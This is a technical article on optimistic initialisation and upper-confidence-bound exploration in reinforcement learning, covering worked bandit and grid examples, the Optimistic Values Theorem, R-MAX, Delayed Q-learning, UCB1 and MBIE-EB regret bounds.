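# Optimistic initialisation and upper confidence bounds for exploration in reinforcement learning

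## Why an agent should overestimate what it has not tried

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. Sutton and Barto (2015) identify three features of such problems in a draft of *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook. The agent's actions influence what it observes later, nobody tells it which action was right, and the consequences of an action may take a long time to appear. Together these features create the problem of exploration. An agent gets data only about the actions it takes, so one that always takes the action with the best record so far may never discover a better one.

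One family of solutions deliberately sets the agent's estimates too high where it has little data, then has the agent take the action with the highest estimate. Optimistic initialisation starts the estimates high, and experience then lowers them. Upper confidence bounds add an explicit measure of uncertainty to each estimate.

### Values, estimates and regret

The usual model of a task is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At every step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. The reward and the new state depend only on s and a.

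The discount factor γ makes a reward t steps away count γ^t times as much as an immediate one. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third as much. Discounting also bounds the return, which is the discounted sum of future rewards, from above. If no reward exceeds R_max, the return cannot exceed G_max = R_max(1 + γ + γ² + …) = R_max/(1−γ), which is 100 when R_max is 1 and γ is 0.99.

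A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its action value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Write Q⋆(s,a) for the highest action value that any policy can reach. An agent that knew Q⋆ could simply be greedy, taking the action with the largest value in each state, and that would be optimal. A learning agent has only estimates. It usually improves them by temporal-difference learning, which after each step computes an error

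δ = r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

and moves Q(s,a) a fraction α of the way towards closing it. Here a′ is the next action, either the one the agent takes or the one with the highest estimate. The target r + γQ(s′,a′) contains another of the agent's own estimates, so information about a distant reward travels backwards one state at a time, and so does an error.

The simplest way to store the estimates is a table with one entry per state and action, but large tasks have too many states for that. The agent can instead describe each state and action by a vector of features x(s,a), fixed in advance, and estimate the value as a weighted sum of them. The update then becomes w ← w + αδx(s,a), where w is the vector of weights. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) notes that a table is the special case with one feature per entry. A neural network learns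 its features during training, and each weight moves in proportion to its effect on the estimate. The choice matters a great deal for optimism because an update to shared weights, unlike an update to a table entry, also changes the estimates of actions the agent has never taken.

Regret measures how well an agent explores, as the total reward lost compared with acting optimally from the start. An agent that settles on a second-best policy loses a little reward at every step, so its regret grows in proportion to time. When regret grows more slowly than time, the average loss per step goes to zero. The simplest setting for studying regret is the bandit, a task with a single state in which actions (called arms) have no delayed consequences.

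### Why random actions are slow

The common default is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise acts greedily. Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, note that most work still prefers such undirected methods, and suggest that the alternatives are harder to use. Random noise guarantees that the agent tries every action now and then, but it is a poor way to carry out a long plan.

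Suppose an agent must make N correct moves in a row to reach a reward, choosing between two actions each time. If it chooses uniformly at random, it succeeds on average once in 2^N attempts. That is once in 1,024 attempts for ten moves and once in 1.1 × 10^15 for fifty, which would take about 36 years at a million attempts per second.

Osband, Van Roy and Wen (2014) analysed such a chain in *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*. The agent starts at the left end, and only the rightmost of N states gives a reward. Each move to the right fails with probability 1/N, and an episode is just long enough to reach the reward if every step goes right. Until the agent first succeeds, every reward is zero, so the estimates it fits to its data are zero too, and greedy choice is random. The agent therefore needs at least about 2^(N−1) episodes on average to see the reward once.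 Better features do not help, because there are no nonzero rewards to generalise from.

A small penalty along the way makes exploration even harder. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives a "deep-sea" example in which a boat starts at the top left of an N × N grid and sinks one row per step, moving left or right each time. Each move to the right along the diagonal carries a penalty of 0.01/N. A chest in the bottom right corner holds either treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1, with equal odds, and the agent does not know in advance which action moves the boat right in each cell. If the chest holds treasure, moving right at every step gives a total reward of 0.99.

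An ε-greedy agent soon learns that moving right is penalised. In every cell where it has learned this, it moves right only by random choice, with probability ε/2. At ε = 0.1, its chance of moving right in ten such cells in a row is about 1 in 10^13, far lower than if it chose each move by coin toss.

An agent that acts on its best guesses, with no noise, fails because it stays away from the chest, which is worth zero on average and carries a penalty to reach. Osband and his co-authors also consider "myopic" exploration, which takes an apparently poor action only if that single step will be informative. This fails too, because once the agent knows which action is which in the starting cell, another step to the right carries a penalty and teaches it nothing immediately. The task requires deep exploration, which means taking several steps to reach a place where the agent can learn something.

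An agent that assumes there is treasure until it has seen otherwise goes right wherever it knows which action does so. In each episode it learns the correct action in at least one more diagonal cell, so it finishes within N episodes. A randomised agent draws one plausible set of values before each episode and acts greedily on it. It assumes there is treasure about half the time, so it takes about twice as long.

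| Exploration method in the deep-sea task | Expected episodes to learn | With N = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy on best guesses | infinite | infinite |
| Myopic | infinite | infinite |
| Random noise | order of 2^N | 10^15 or more |
| Randomised values | order of N | about 100 |
| Optimistic values | order of N | at most 50 |

These are worst cases, chosen to be hard. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) credits Koenig and Simmons (1993) and Jin and colleagues (2018) with the general result that random exploration can take time exponential in the length of the task, and adds that worst-case analysis cannot explain why it so often works in practice. An earlier paper, *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023), proposed a measure of difficulty intended to explain this better. Bounds based on it correlated closely with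 the performance of PPO, a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm, on 155 deterministic tasks. The algorithm behind those bounds estimates the value of random play, looks a few steps ahead if necessary, and then acts greedily. Random exploration is enough in tasks where this finds a good policy. Optimism is worth using in tasks like the chain, where random play almost never reaches a reward.

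### The principle of optimism

Optimism means acting greedily on value estimates that are at or above the best achievable values. If the action an optimistic agent takes is as good as estimated, the agent collects the high return. If it is not, the new data correct the overestimate, lowering it until some other action looks better. When the estimate for a good action is too low, however, the error may persist, because a greedy agent avoids the action and never collects the data that would raise the estimate.

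A two-armed bandit shows the effect of optimistic initial estimates. Arm A always gives a reward of 0.5 and arm B always gives 0.8. The agent is greedy and moves an arm's estimate a tenth of the way towards each reward it receives from that arm. If both estimates start at zero and the agent happens to try A first, A's estimate rises to 0.05, B's stays at zero, and the agent plays A forever. If both start at 1, the highest possible reward, each try lowers the estimate of the arm tried, so the agent switches between the arms at first. A's estimate after n tries is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9^n, which drops below 0.8 at the fifth try, while B's never falls below 0.8. The fifth try of A is the agent's 24th choice, and from then on it plays only B.

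In tasks with many states, the temporal-difference update passes optimistic estimates back to earlier actions. The target for an early action includes the estimated value of the next state, which stays high as long as that state has an untried action. An action that leads towards unexplored states therefore keeps a high estimate even after the agent has taken it many times. Optimism can thus produce deep exploration without an explicit plan to explore.

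Optimistic initialisation puts the excess in the starting values by setting every estimate at or above G_max, or at any lower figure certain to exceed the true values. In a task that gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, zero is optimistic because no return can be positive. Nothing else in the learning algorithm has to change. The agent needs no record of how often it has tried each action, because the estimate itself contains the remaining excess. R-MAX, a well-known related algorithm, builds the same assumption into a learned model of the task.

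Alternatively, the agent can compute the excess separately. For each action, it keeps an ordinary estimate of the value and a confidence radius, which is how far the true value could plausibly exceed the estimate given the data. It then takes the action with the largest sum of the two. This sum is an upper confidence bound, and UCB1 is the best-known bandit algorithm that uses one. An action can rank first because its estimate is high or because its radius is large. For simple averages, the radius shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of tries.

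Many methods for larger problems use looser substitutes for the radius. Wahab and colleagues add a "value bonus" directly to the action value when the agent chooses an action, and say that it may not be a valid confidence bound. A reward bonus is an extra reward for uncertain transitions, and it affects the action values only through learning. It can therefore encourage an agent to return to a place but, by itself, gives no reason to try an action for the first time. Reward bonuses alone thus lack first-visit optimism, which is a raised value for a state and action that the agent has never tried.

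### The Optimistic Values Theorem

In *Context-Dependent Upper-Confidence Bounds for Directed Exploration*, Kumaraswamy, Schlegel and colleagues (2018) took the central argument about how much optimism guarantees from the 2014 paper on randomised value functions and stated it in a general form, which they call the Optimistic Values Theorem.

The agent acts greedily on Qₜ + Uₜ, where Qₜ is its estimate at step t and Uₜ is its confidence radius. Call the resulting policy π and its true action value Q^π. Let E[·] be the average under a fixed weighting d over states and actions, which might cover only the start states, or every state and action equally. If the agent approximates its values, Q⋆ is the best that its class of functions allows. The theorem has three conditions.

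1. **Optimism.** From some step onwards, E[Qₜ + Uₜ] ≥ E[Q⋆].
2. **Shrinking radius.** E[Uₜ] ≤ f(t), where f(t) goes to zero.
3. **Convergent estimates.** |E[Qₜ − Q^π]| ≤ g(t), where g(t) goes to zero. The estimates approach the true values of the policy the agent is currently following.

Under these conditions the current policy falls short of the optimum by at most f(t) + g(t). The proof adds and subtracts the optimistic value:

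E[Q⋆ − Q^π] = E[Q⋆ − (Qₜ + Uₜ)] + E[(Qₜ + Uₜ) − Q^π]

By the first condition, the first term on the right is zero or negative, so dropping it cannot make the right-hand side smaller. The other two conditions bound the remaining terms, E[Qₜ − Q^π] + E[Uₜ], by g(t) + f(t). Summing f(t) + g(t) over time, from the step at which optimism takes hold, gives a bound on the regret. If both shrink as 1/√t, for instance, regret grows no faster than the square root of time.

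The proof is short because the three conditions already assume nearly everything it needs. It does not use the assumption that the agent acts greedily. Greedy choice matters for whether an algorithm can satisfy all three conditions at once, because it leads the agent to test its highest estimates. Kumaraswamy and colleagues present the theorem as a statement of what one would need to show about a given algorithm, but they did not show it for their own.

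No two of the conditions imply the third. Suppose the radius is zero and the agent never updates its estimates from G_max. The values are optimistic and the radius has vanished, but the estimates are unrelated to the policy's true value. Or take the two-armed bandit again, with perfectly accurate estimates of 0.5 for arm A and 0.8 for arm B, a radius that stays at 0.4 for A, and no radius for B. The agent always chooses A, which scores 0.9 against B's 0.8, and loses 0.3 in expected reward on every step. The first and third conditions hold, but the second fails because A's radius never shrinks.

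The paper argues those two cases in general terms. The remaining case is the ordinary greedy agent. In the deep-sea task with treasure in the chest, this agent learns from the start that its policy of going left is worth exactly zero. That estimate is correct, and the agent has no confidence radius to shrink. The optimal policy is worth 0.99, and the agent lacks only the optimism to try it.

Bandits allow a stronger result because the proof can use the agent's greedy choice. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis*, assumes only that, with high probability, every estimate lies within its radius of the truth and the radius shrinks at the usual rate. Consider an arm whose mean is Δ below the best. After on the order of log T/Δ² tries, where T is the total number of steps, its radius is below Δ/4. If its estimate is also within Δ/4 of the truth,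 its upper confidence bound is at least Δ/2 below the best mean. The best arm's bound is at most Δ/4 below that mean, so the agent cannot choose the worse arm again. This argument does not carry over as simply to problems with many states, because the value of an action depends on what the agent does later and its policy keeps changing.

The full argument exists for some algorithms. In their 2014 paper, Osband and colleagues applied it to randomised least-squares value iteration (RLSVI), which draws a random value function before each episode and follows it greedily. They split the regret of each episode into an optimism term, which is zero or negative on average, and a concentration term, which vanishes as data accumulate. They count an estimate as optimistic only if its expected value is at least as high as that of the truth after any convex, increasing function is applied to both, which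 is a stricter test than comparing averages. A maximum over actions is such a function, which helps the estimates stay optimistic when one state's values are used to compute the previous state's.

Their regret bound applies to tabular problems with fixed-length episodes, and it averages over a prior distribution of tasks. *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2019) later proved a bound for the same setting without that averaging. Its proof requires only that each random draw have a significant probability of being optimistic, so the agent need not always be optimistic.

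Optimistic initialisation has no separate radius, but the theorem can still describe it if we split the agent's single number for each arm into what the data support and the excess left over from the starting value, and treat that excess as Uₜ. In the two-armed example, the excess after n tries is 0.5 × 0.9^n for A and 0.2 × 0.9^n for B. B's excess goes to zero, but A's stays at about 0.3 after the fifth try because the agent never tries A again. The second condition therefore holds if the weighting d covers only the arm that an optimal agent would play, but fails if d counts both arms equally, even though the agent plays optimally from the 25th choice on.

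The excess can disappear too soon. Only learning removes it, and the step size sets how fast, whether or not the agent has seen enough to be sure. If rewards are noisy and a few bad ones pull B's estimate below A's true value, the first condition fails, and a greedy agent may never try B again to correct the estimate.

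## Optimistic starting values in a table

A table suits optimistic initialisation because each update changes only one entry, so an untried action stays at G_max until the agent takes it.

### A corridor with one reward

In a corridor of 50 cells, for example, an agent can move left or right. Moving left in the first cell or right in the last cell leaves it where it is. Moving right in the last cell gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, every entry starts at 100.

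Suppose the agent uses Q-learning, whose target includes the highest estimate in the next state, and makes full updates, which replace the old estimate with the target. In cell 1 the two actions tie, and the agent happens to try left. The target is 0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99, so the estimate for left drops to 99. Right is still 100, so the agent moves right, and that estimate also drops to 99. In cell 2 the agent again tries left first and returns to cell 1, where the highest estimate is now 99, so the estimate for left in cell 2 drops to 0.99 × 99 = 98.01.

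In cell 1, the estimates for both actions are now 99. If the agent moves left into the wall again, the estimate for left falls to 98.01 and the agent then moves right. The target for that move is 0.99 times the best estimate in cell 2, which is 100 because right is still untried there. The target is therefore 99, so the estimate for right in cell 1 does not fall. In this way, an untried action keeps estimates high any number of cells away, with a 1% reduction per move.

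Even if every tie goes the wrong way, the agent spends only about three steps on each cell and collects its first reward on step 150. An agent that moves at random needs 2,550 steps on average. Once the agent has found the reward, the target for moving right in the last cell is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. That entry never falls, so the agent stays there. An agent can behave perfectly while many of its estimates are still far too high. Here, the estimate for moving right in cell 1 is still 99, although the true value is about 61.

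Discounting limits how far the agent will travel to try something new. If it knows a place that gives a reward of 0.5 on every step, which is worth 50, it will leave for an untried action 68 moves away (100 × 0.99^68 = 50.5) but not for one 69 moves away. This is the right decision, because at that distance even receiving the maximum reward forever after arriving would be worth less than staying.

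### How long the starting value lasts

Full updates work in the corridor because nothing there is random. When rewards are noisy, the agent needs a smaller step size α to average over several of them, and α then also determines how long the optimism lasts. McGill University's *Multi-arm Bandits*, a set of lecture slides from winter 2026, gives the formula for a bandit with constant α. After n visits the estimate is

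(1−α)^n × (starting value) + Σ α(1−α)^(n−i) × (i-th reward), summed over i = 1 to n.

After n updates with step size α, the starting value has a weight of (1−α)^n in the estimate. In tasks with many states, the update targets also contain other optimistic estimates, so the optimism lasts much longer. The extreme case is a state whose only action leads back to itself and gives no reward. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, its target is 0.99 times its own estimate, so each update removes only a fraction α(1−γ) of the value.

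| Step size α | Visits for the starting value's share to halve | Updates for the unrewarded loop to lose half its value (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 139 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 693 |
| 0.01 | 69 | about 6,900 |
| 0.001 | 693 | about 69,000 |

Slow decay is useful when there is something left to find nearby. In a dead end it is a waste of time.

Sutton and Barto's well-known demonstration used 2,000 randomly generated bandits with ten arms each. The arms' mean rewards came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each reward had added noise of variance 1. One agent was greedy and started every estimate at +5, far above almost any true mean. The other started every estimate at zero and chose an arm at random 10% of the time. Both used a step size of α = 0.1. The optimistic agent did worse at first because it explored more, then overtook the other agent as its exploration decreased.

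The optimistic starting values also make the agent's early results go up and down. A first reward r changes an arm's estimate from 5 to 4.5 + 0.1r, which is almost always below 5, so the agent tries all ten arms in its first ten steps. On the eleventh, it returns to the arm with the best first reward, which is more likely than a random pick to be the best arm. A second reward then lowers that arm's estimate to a little over 4, below the other nine, so the agent tries those again.

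### A better action lost to bad luck

Kumaraswamy and colleagues built a one-state task in which the better action is also the noisier one. Left always gives a reward of 1. Right gives −5, −2, 2, 5 or 10 with equal probability, which averages 2. Suppose a greedy agent estimates only the immediate reward, starts both estimates at 10 and uses α = 0.5. If right's first two rewards are both −5, the estimate for right falls to 2.5 and then to −1.25. The estimate for left never drops below 1, so the agent never tries right again.

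That start has a probability of 1 in 25, but five of the 25 equally likely pairs of rewards leave the estimate for right at 1 or lower after two tries. The estimate can also fall this far later. It can never exceed 10, so two consecutive rewards of −5 will always pull it below 1, and such a pair takes 30 tries on average to occur. The agent is therefore certain to abandon the better action eventually. A higher starting value only delays this, because at α = 0.5 the latest reward always makes up half of the estimate.

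A much smaller step size solves the problem, but slowly. At α = 0.001, right's estimate settles near 2 and typically strays from it by only about 0.12. However, left's estimate must fall from 10 to about 2 before the agent stops choosing left, which takes around 2,200 tries. Sarsa is a form of temporal-difference learning whose target uses the action the agent takes next. Kumaraswamy and colleagues ran it with optimistic starting values for 20,000 steps, and it came close to optimal behaviour at α = 0.001, the best setting they found. At other step sizes its values fell too quickly and it failed in a significant share of runs.

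### Even-Dar and Mansour's guarantee

In 2001 Even-Dar and Mansour, in *Convergence of Optimistic and Incremental Q-Learning*, proved that greedy Q-learning can avoid such failures if the starting values are high enough and the step sizes shrink. G_max itself may not be high enough. If α_i is the step size at the i-th try of an action, the starting value keeps a share

β_T = (1−α₁)(1−α₂)…(1−α_T)

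after T tries. They therefore start every entry at G_max/β_T, so that what remains after T tries is still G_max. (They write V_max for G_max.) All rewards must lie between 0 and R_max, and every state must be reachable from every other. The proof has four steps.

1. **The estimate stays optimistic for T tries.** Until then the starting value contributes at least G_max, and everything else in the estimate is zero or positive. Bad luck cannot push the estimate below the true value during this time.
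2. **After T tries, noise is small.** Choose T large enough that, with high probability, the weighted average of the noise never again exceeds (1−γ)ε, where ε is the error one is willing to accept. If the targets used the true optimal values of the next states, the estimate would then be at most (1−γ)ε too low. Whatever remains of the starting value can only raise it.
3. **Errors do not build up.** The targets actually contain the agent's own estimates. If those are at most ε too low, they add at most γε to the error, and (1−γ)ε + γε = ε. By induction, the best estimate in each state is never more than ε too low.
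4. **Greedy choice does the rest.** Consider the actions that the agent takes infinitely often. Their estimates converge to the true values that are possible using only those actions. Since the agent is greedy, each of them must also match the best estimate in its state, which is at most ε too low. None of them can therefore be more than ε worse than optimal.

With probability at least 1−δ, the agent's policy is eventually within (ε+Δ)/(1−γ) of optimal, where δ is a chosen failure probability and Δ is any positive number. At γ = 0.99 this bound is 100(ε+Δ), so ε has to be small. If ε is smaller than the gap between the best and second-best actions in every state, the agent ends up with an optimal policy. The theorem gives no limit on how long this takes.

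The starting values can be so large that they could take very long to fall. Suppose α stays at 0.1 for the first 100 tries and shrinks only after that. With T = 100, β_T is 0.9^100, and the starting value is about 37,650 times G_max. In the corridor, every entry would start at nearly 3.8 million, although no return can exceed 100. If α stayed at 0.1 throughout, the unrewarded loop's value would need about 10,500 updates just to fall to G_max.

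Plain averaging, with α_n = 1/n, has the opposite problem. The first step size is 1, so the first visit erases the starting value. β_T is therefore zero, and no finite starting value is high enough. The paper's bound on T assumes step sizes of the form 1/n^ω, which also start at 1, so the paper has this problem too. Using 1/(n+1) instead of 1/n makes β_T equal to 1/(T+1), and the starting value for T = 100 is then only 101 times G_max. UCB-H, a later form of tabular Q-learning, also has a first step size of 1, but it adds an explicit bonus to every update. Even-Dar and Mansour's second algorithm, incremental Q-learning, raises the value of an action while the agent is not choosing it.

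### Waiting for enough data

The agent can also leave an estimate at its starting value until it has enough data to replace it. R-MAX does this with a learned model of the task. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) introduced it to give a formal justification for optimism, which researchers had previously treated as useful but ad hoc.

The agent starts by marking every state-action pair as unknown. In its model, an unknown action always leads to an invented state that gives the maximum reward forever. The agent records where each action really leads, and after a set number of tries it marks the action as known and copies the observed frequencies into the model. At each stage it computes the best policy for the model and follows it.

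*The many faces of optimism* (2008) expresses the same assumption in discounted values by splitting each estimate into two parts. The part for ordinary reward starts at zero, and the part for exploration starts at R_max/(1−γ).

Brafman and Tennenholtz's central argument is that the agent always either performs well or learns something. The model never underestimates the reward the best policy can earn, and it is accurate, or nearly so, about everything marked as known. If the agent's actual reward falls short of the optimum, the model must have overestimated that reward, which it can do only for unknown actions. If the average reward over a planning period falls short by x, the agent tries an unknown action during that period with probability at least x/R_max. The agent can make only a limited number of such tries before everything is known, so it can do badly only a limited number of times.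 The proof holds even in two-player games where an opponent tries to prevent the agent from learning.

Unlike Even-Dar and Mansour's theorem, this argument gives a time limit. With high probability, R-MAX comes close to the best achievable average reward within a number of steps that is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, the planning period and the required precision. But the limit is very loose, because the number of tries required before an action becomes known grows as (4NTR_max/ε)³, for N states and a planning period of T steps. With ten states, ten steps, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 64 billion tries of each action. The proof does not cover practical thresholds, which are far lower.

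The original algorithm also records an action's reward only on the first try, which is fine if the reward never varies. In the one-state task, it has a 2/5 chance of recording −5 or −2 for right and then settling on left. *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) analyses a version that averages the first m rewards and leaves the action's value untouched until it has all of them. The probability that the average for right falls below 1 is about 3% with m = 100 and less than 1 in 10,000 with m = 400. If this does happen, the mistake is permanent, because this version ignores all later data about a known action.

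Delayed Q-learning (2006) applies the same idea without a model. The agent collects m targets for an action and averages them. If the average is at least 2ε₁ below the current estimate, where ε₁ is a small margin, the estimate drops to the average plus ε₁. Otherwise it stays the same. The added ε₁ helps keep the new estimate at or above the true value. Each change lowers an estimate by at least ε₁, so an entry that starts at 100 can change at most 1,000 times if ε₁ = 0.1. If an attempted update fails and no other estimate has changed since the attempt began, the agent stops collecting data for that action until another estimate changes.

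Strehl and colleagues prove their bounds for both algorithms from three conditions, which resemble those of the Optimistic Values Theorem. First, the estimates must never be more than ε too low. Second, they must be close to the current policy's value in a task that matches the real one for known actions and gives the estimated value as the reward for unknown ones. The third condition replaces a shrinking radius with a limit on the total number of changes to the estimates and tries of unknown actions. The algorithms' rules enforce that limit, so these conditions can be verified.

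The resulting bounds limit the number of steps on which the agent's policy is more than ε worse than optimal. For S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring logarithmic factors, they are:

- R-MAX: S²A / (ε³(1−γ)⁶)
- Delayed Q-learning: SA / (ε⁴(1−γ)⁸)

R-MAX has to learn the probability of every possible next state, which is why its bound includes S². Delayed Q-learning needs only one accurate number per action, but its bound worsens faster as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 1 (1% of G_max), its bound is lower than R-MAX's only in tasks with more than about 10,000 states. Strehl and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on Delayed Q-learning's dependence on S in the worst case. They warn that such bounds can be too pessimistic for practical tasks.

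*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) applies the R-MAX argument to tasks in which the reward depends on what happened earlier, such as fetching a key before opening a door. A small automaton tracks the agent's progress. Ordinary R-MAX would have to learn the effects of every action again at each stage. The paper's algorithm, QR-Max, learns how the environment works once and learns the automaton separately. With 100 states, four actions, ten stages and 100 tries per action, R-MAX needs about 400,000 tries. QR-Max needs about 41,000 if the automaton is deterministic, because it then has to observe each of the automaton's transitions only once.

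### Starting no higher than necessary

Someone who knows more about a task than just its largest reward can start the entries below G_max and still be optimistic. Strehl and colleagues show that the bound for Delayed Q-learning then scales in proportion to the total amount by which the starting values exceed the optimal values of their states. For R-MAX, the bound depends on how many actions have starting values no lower than their state's optimal value minus ε, and the agent need not explore the others. If every entry starts just ε above the optimal value of its state, the bound for Delayed Q-learning improves greatly, but the one for R-MAX hardly changes.

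Miskala-Dinç and Prins (2026), in *ReversedQ*, measured the effect in experiments with RandomizedQ, an algorithm for episodes of H steps that explores by randomising its value estimates. With rewards of at most 1, an agent at step h can collect at most H−h+1 in the rest of the episode. RandomizedQ starts its estimates at twice that figure because the proof of its regret bound uses the larger starting value. They removed the factor of two and changed nothing else.

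They tested both versions on two tasks and scored them from 0% for random play to 100% for a policy that knows the task. On a combination lock with five steps and five actions, where one wrong choice ruins the episode, the tighter starting values raised the score from 9.5% to 47.4%, with wide margins of error (±11 and ±17 points). On a chain of 20 states with 50-step episodes, where the large reward is at the far end, the score rose from 21.8% to 47.0% (±1 and ±3 points). Updating backwards from the end of each episode and changing when the algorithm refreshes its estimates brought the scores to 78.8% on the lock and 61.8% on the chain.

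The gain would probably be smaller for plain optimistic Q-learning, because RandomizedQ periodically resets some of its estimates to their starting values and has to unlearn the excess optimism each time. The published regret bound also applies to the higher starting values, and Miskala-Dinç and Prins support the lower ones with experiments but no new proof.

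## Confidence bounds in a table

A confidence radius depends on the number of tries, so it shrinks only as evidence accumulates, whereas the excess from an optimistic starting value also depends on the step size.

### The UCB1 radius

UCB1 plays every arm of a bandit once, then always plays the arm whose average reward plus radius is highest. An arm's radius is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of plays so far and n is the number of plays of that arm. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) proved the algorithm's guarantee for rewards between 0 and 1 in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*.

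The formula comes from the Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality, which limits how often an average is misleading. If an arm's true mean is μ, then for any c ≥ 0

P(average of n rewards ≤ μ − c) ≤ exp(−2nc²).

Setting the right-hand side to t^−4 gives 2nc² = 4 ln t, so c = √(2 ln t / n). The probability of error has to fall this fast because the agent makes a new comparison at every step, and the proof must cover every possible number of earlier plays of each arm. For two arms at step t there are fewer than t² combinations, and in each, either average could mislead the agent, so the total probability is at most 2/t². Summing this over all steps gives π²/3, so misleading averages cause at most about 3.3 wrong plays of an arm in expectation, however long the agent runs.

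At t = 1000 the radius is 1.18 after ten plays of an arm and 0.37 after 100. The larger figure exceeds the range of possible rewards, so after ten plays the bound doesn't rule out any possible value. Unlike an optimistic starting value, an arm's radius grows while the agent plays other arms, because of the ln t term, until the agent tries that arm again.

Auer and colleagues proved that in T plays UCB1 chooses an arm whose mean reward is Δ below the best an average of at most 8 ln T/Δ² plus about 4.3 times. If two arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, and otherwise 0, this bound allows about 9,200 plays of the worse arm in the first 100,000. The asymptotic minimum that Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 comes to about 260 plays for the same case.

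Part of the difference is that UCB1's radius does not depend on how much the rewards vary. In their 2002 experiments, Auer and colleagues also tried a radius that uses an estimate of each arm's variance and is at most about a third as large as UCB1's. This version did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly every test, but they could not prove a regret bound for it. An ε-greedy agent with a shrinking ε usually did best, but they had tuned it for each task and given it the true gap between the two best arms. Its performance fell quickly when the tuning was poor.

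### Recovering from bad luck

In the one-state task of the previous section, left always gives 1 and right averages 2, but two early rewards of −5 could make a greedy agent abandon right forever. Rewards range from −5 to 10, so UCB1's radius has to be 15 times as large as it is for rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent has played each action twice and right gave −5 both times.

| Plays so far | Upper bound for left | Upper bound for right | Next play |
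|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 + 17.7 = 18.7 | −5 + 17.7 = 12.7 | left |
| 5 | 1 + 15.5 = 16.5 | −5 + 19.0 = 14.0 | left |
| 6 | 1 + 14.2 = 15.2 | −5 + 20.1 = 15.1 | left |
| 7 | 1 + 13.2 = 14.2 | −5 + 20.9 = 15.9 | right |

The agent returns to right on its eighth play. More bad luck would delay the next return but not prevent it, because the confidence radius for right keeps growing while the agent plays left.

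The theorem's guarantee is weak here because the gap is only a fifteenth of the reward range. It allows about 17,800 plays of left in the first 20,000. The actual number is much lower. The two upper bounds balance when the agent has played left about 2,000 times, which is close to the 2,200 tries that an optimistic starting value of 10 needed at α = 0.001. UCB1 thus needs a similar number of tries without anyone having to find the right step size.

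### Passing uncertainty back

When there are many states, a confidence radius that depends only on how often the agent has tried an action leads to myopic exploration, because it ignores uncertainty about later states.

Suppose that any wrong move ends the episode in the earlier task, where the agent must make ten correct moves in a row and has two actions in each cell. The agent keeps ordinary estimates that start at zero, and adds a count-based radius only when it chooses an action. Until it finds the reward, every estimate stays at zero, so it picks whichever action it has tried less often in the current cell. It therefore makes the correct move on every second visit to each cell. If it breaks ties in favour of the wrong action, it first completes the chain in episode 1,024, which is also the average for an agent that moves at random.

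The solution is to include the uncertainty bonus in the learning target as well. Suppose the bonus is 1/√n, and the agent has tried both actions in the first cell 100 times but has moved on from the second cell only once. With γ = 0.99, the wrong move in the first cell is worth 0.1. The correct move is worth at least 0.1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.09, because its target includes the bonus from the second cell. If untried actions also start at G_max, the agent completes the chain by its eleventh episode.

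Meuleau and Bourgine worked on this problem in 1999. Their method, IEQL+, estimates confidence intervals for the action values themselves, and *The many faces of optimism* points out that it can also take the form of an exploration bonus. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, proved a guarantee for a particularly simple method of this kind, MBIE-EB. The agent estimates each action's average reward r̂ and the frequencies p̂ of the next states, then solves

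Q(s,a) = r̂(s,a) + β/√n(s,a) + γ Σ p̂(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over actions a′. The constant β is about G_max times the square root of a logarithm, for the same reason as in UCB1. To see why the estimates stay optimistic, suppose that those for the next states are already at or above the true optimal values. Only sampling error can then make the new estimate too low, and β/√n is large enough to cover that error with high probability. By induction, every estimate is optimistic.

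MBIE-EB's bound, like R-MAX's, grows with S²A, which is worse than Delayed Q-learning's bound. Strehl and Littman nevertheless report that MBIE-EB does far better in practice, so the bounds are a poor guide to choosing an algorithm.

In *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Azar, Osband and Munos (2017) refined the bonus in UCBVI, an algorithm for undiscounted episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. Before each episode, the agent works backwards from the last step through its estimated model, adding a bonus to the estimated value of every action it has tried. It values untried actions at H, the highest possible total reward, and never lets an estimate rise above H or above its value in the previous episode.

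An earlier algorithm, UCRL2, kept a confidence region for the probabilities of all S possible next states. Azar and colleagues needed to bound the error in only one number per action, the average optimal value of the next state. That reduced the regret over T steps from order HS√(AT) to H√(SAT), ignoring logarithmic factors.

The second version bases the bonus on how much the estimated value of the next state varies. Over an episode, these variances add up to the variance of the total reward, which is at most of order H². A more cautious bound, which assumes that the value can vary by as much as H at every step, would give a total of about H³. The regret falls to √(HSAT), which matches the known lower bound once T is at least H³S³A. For 20 states, four actions and ten-step episodes, that threshold is 32 million steps.

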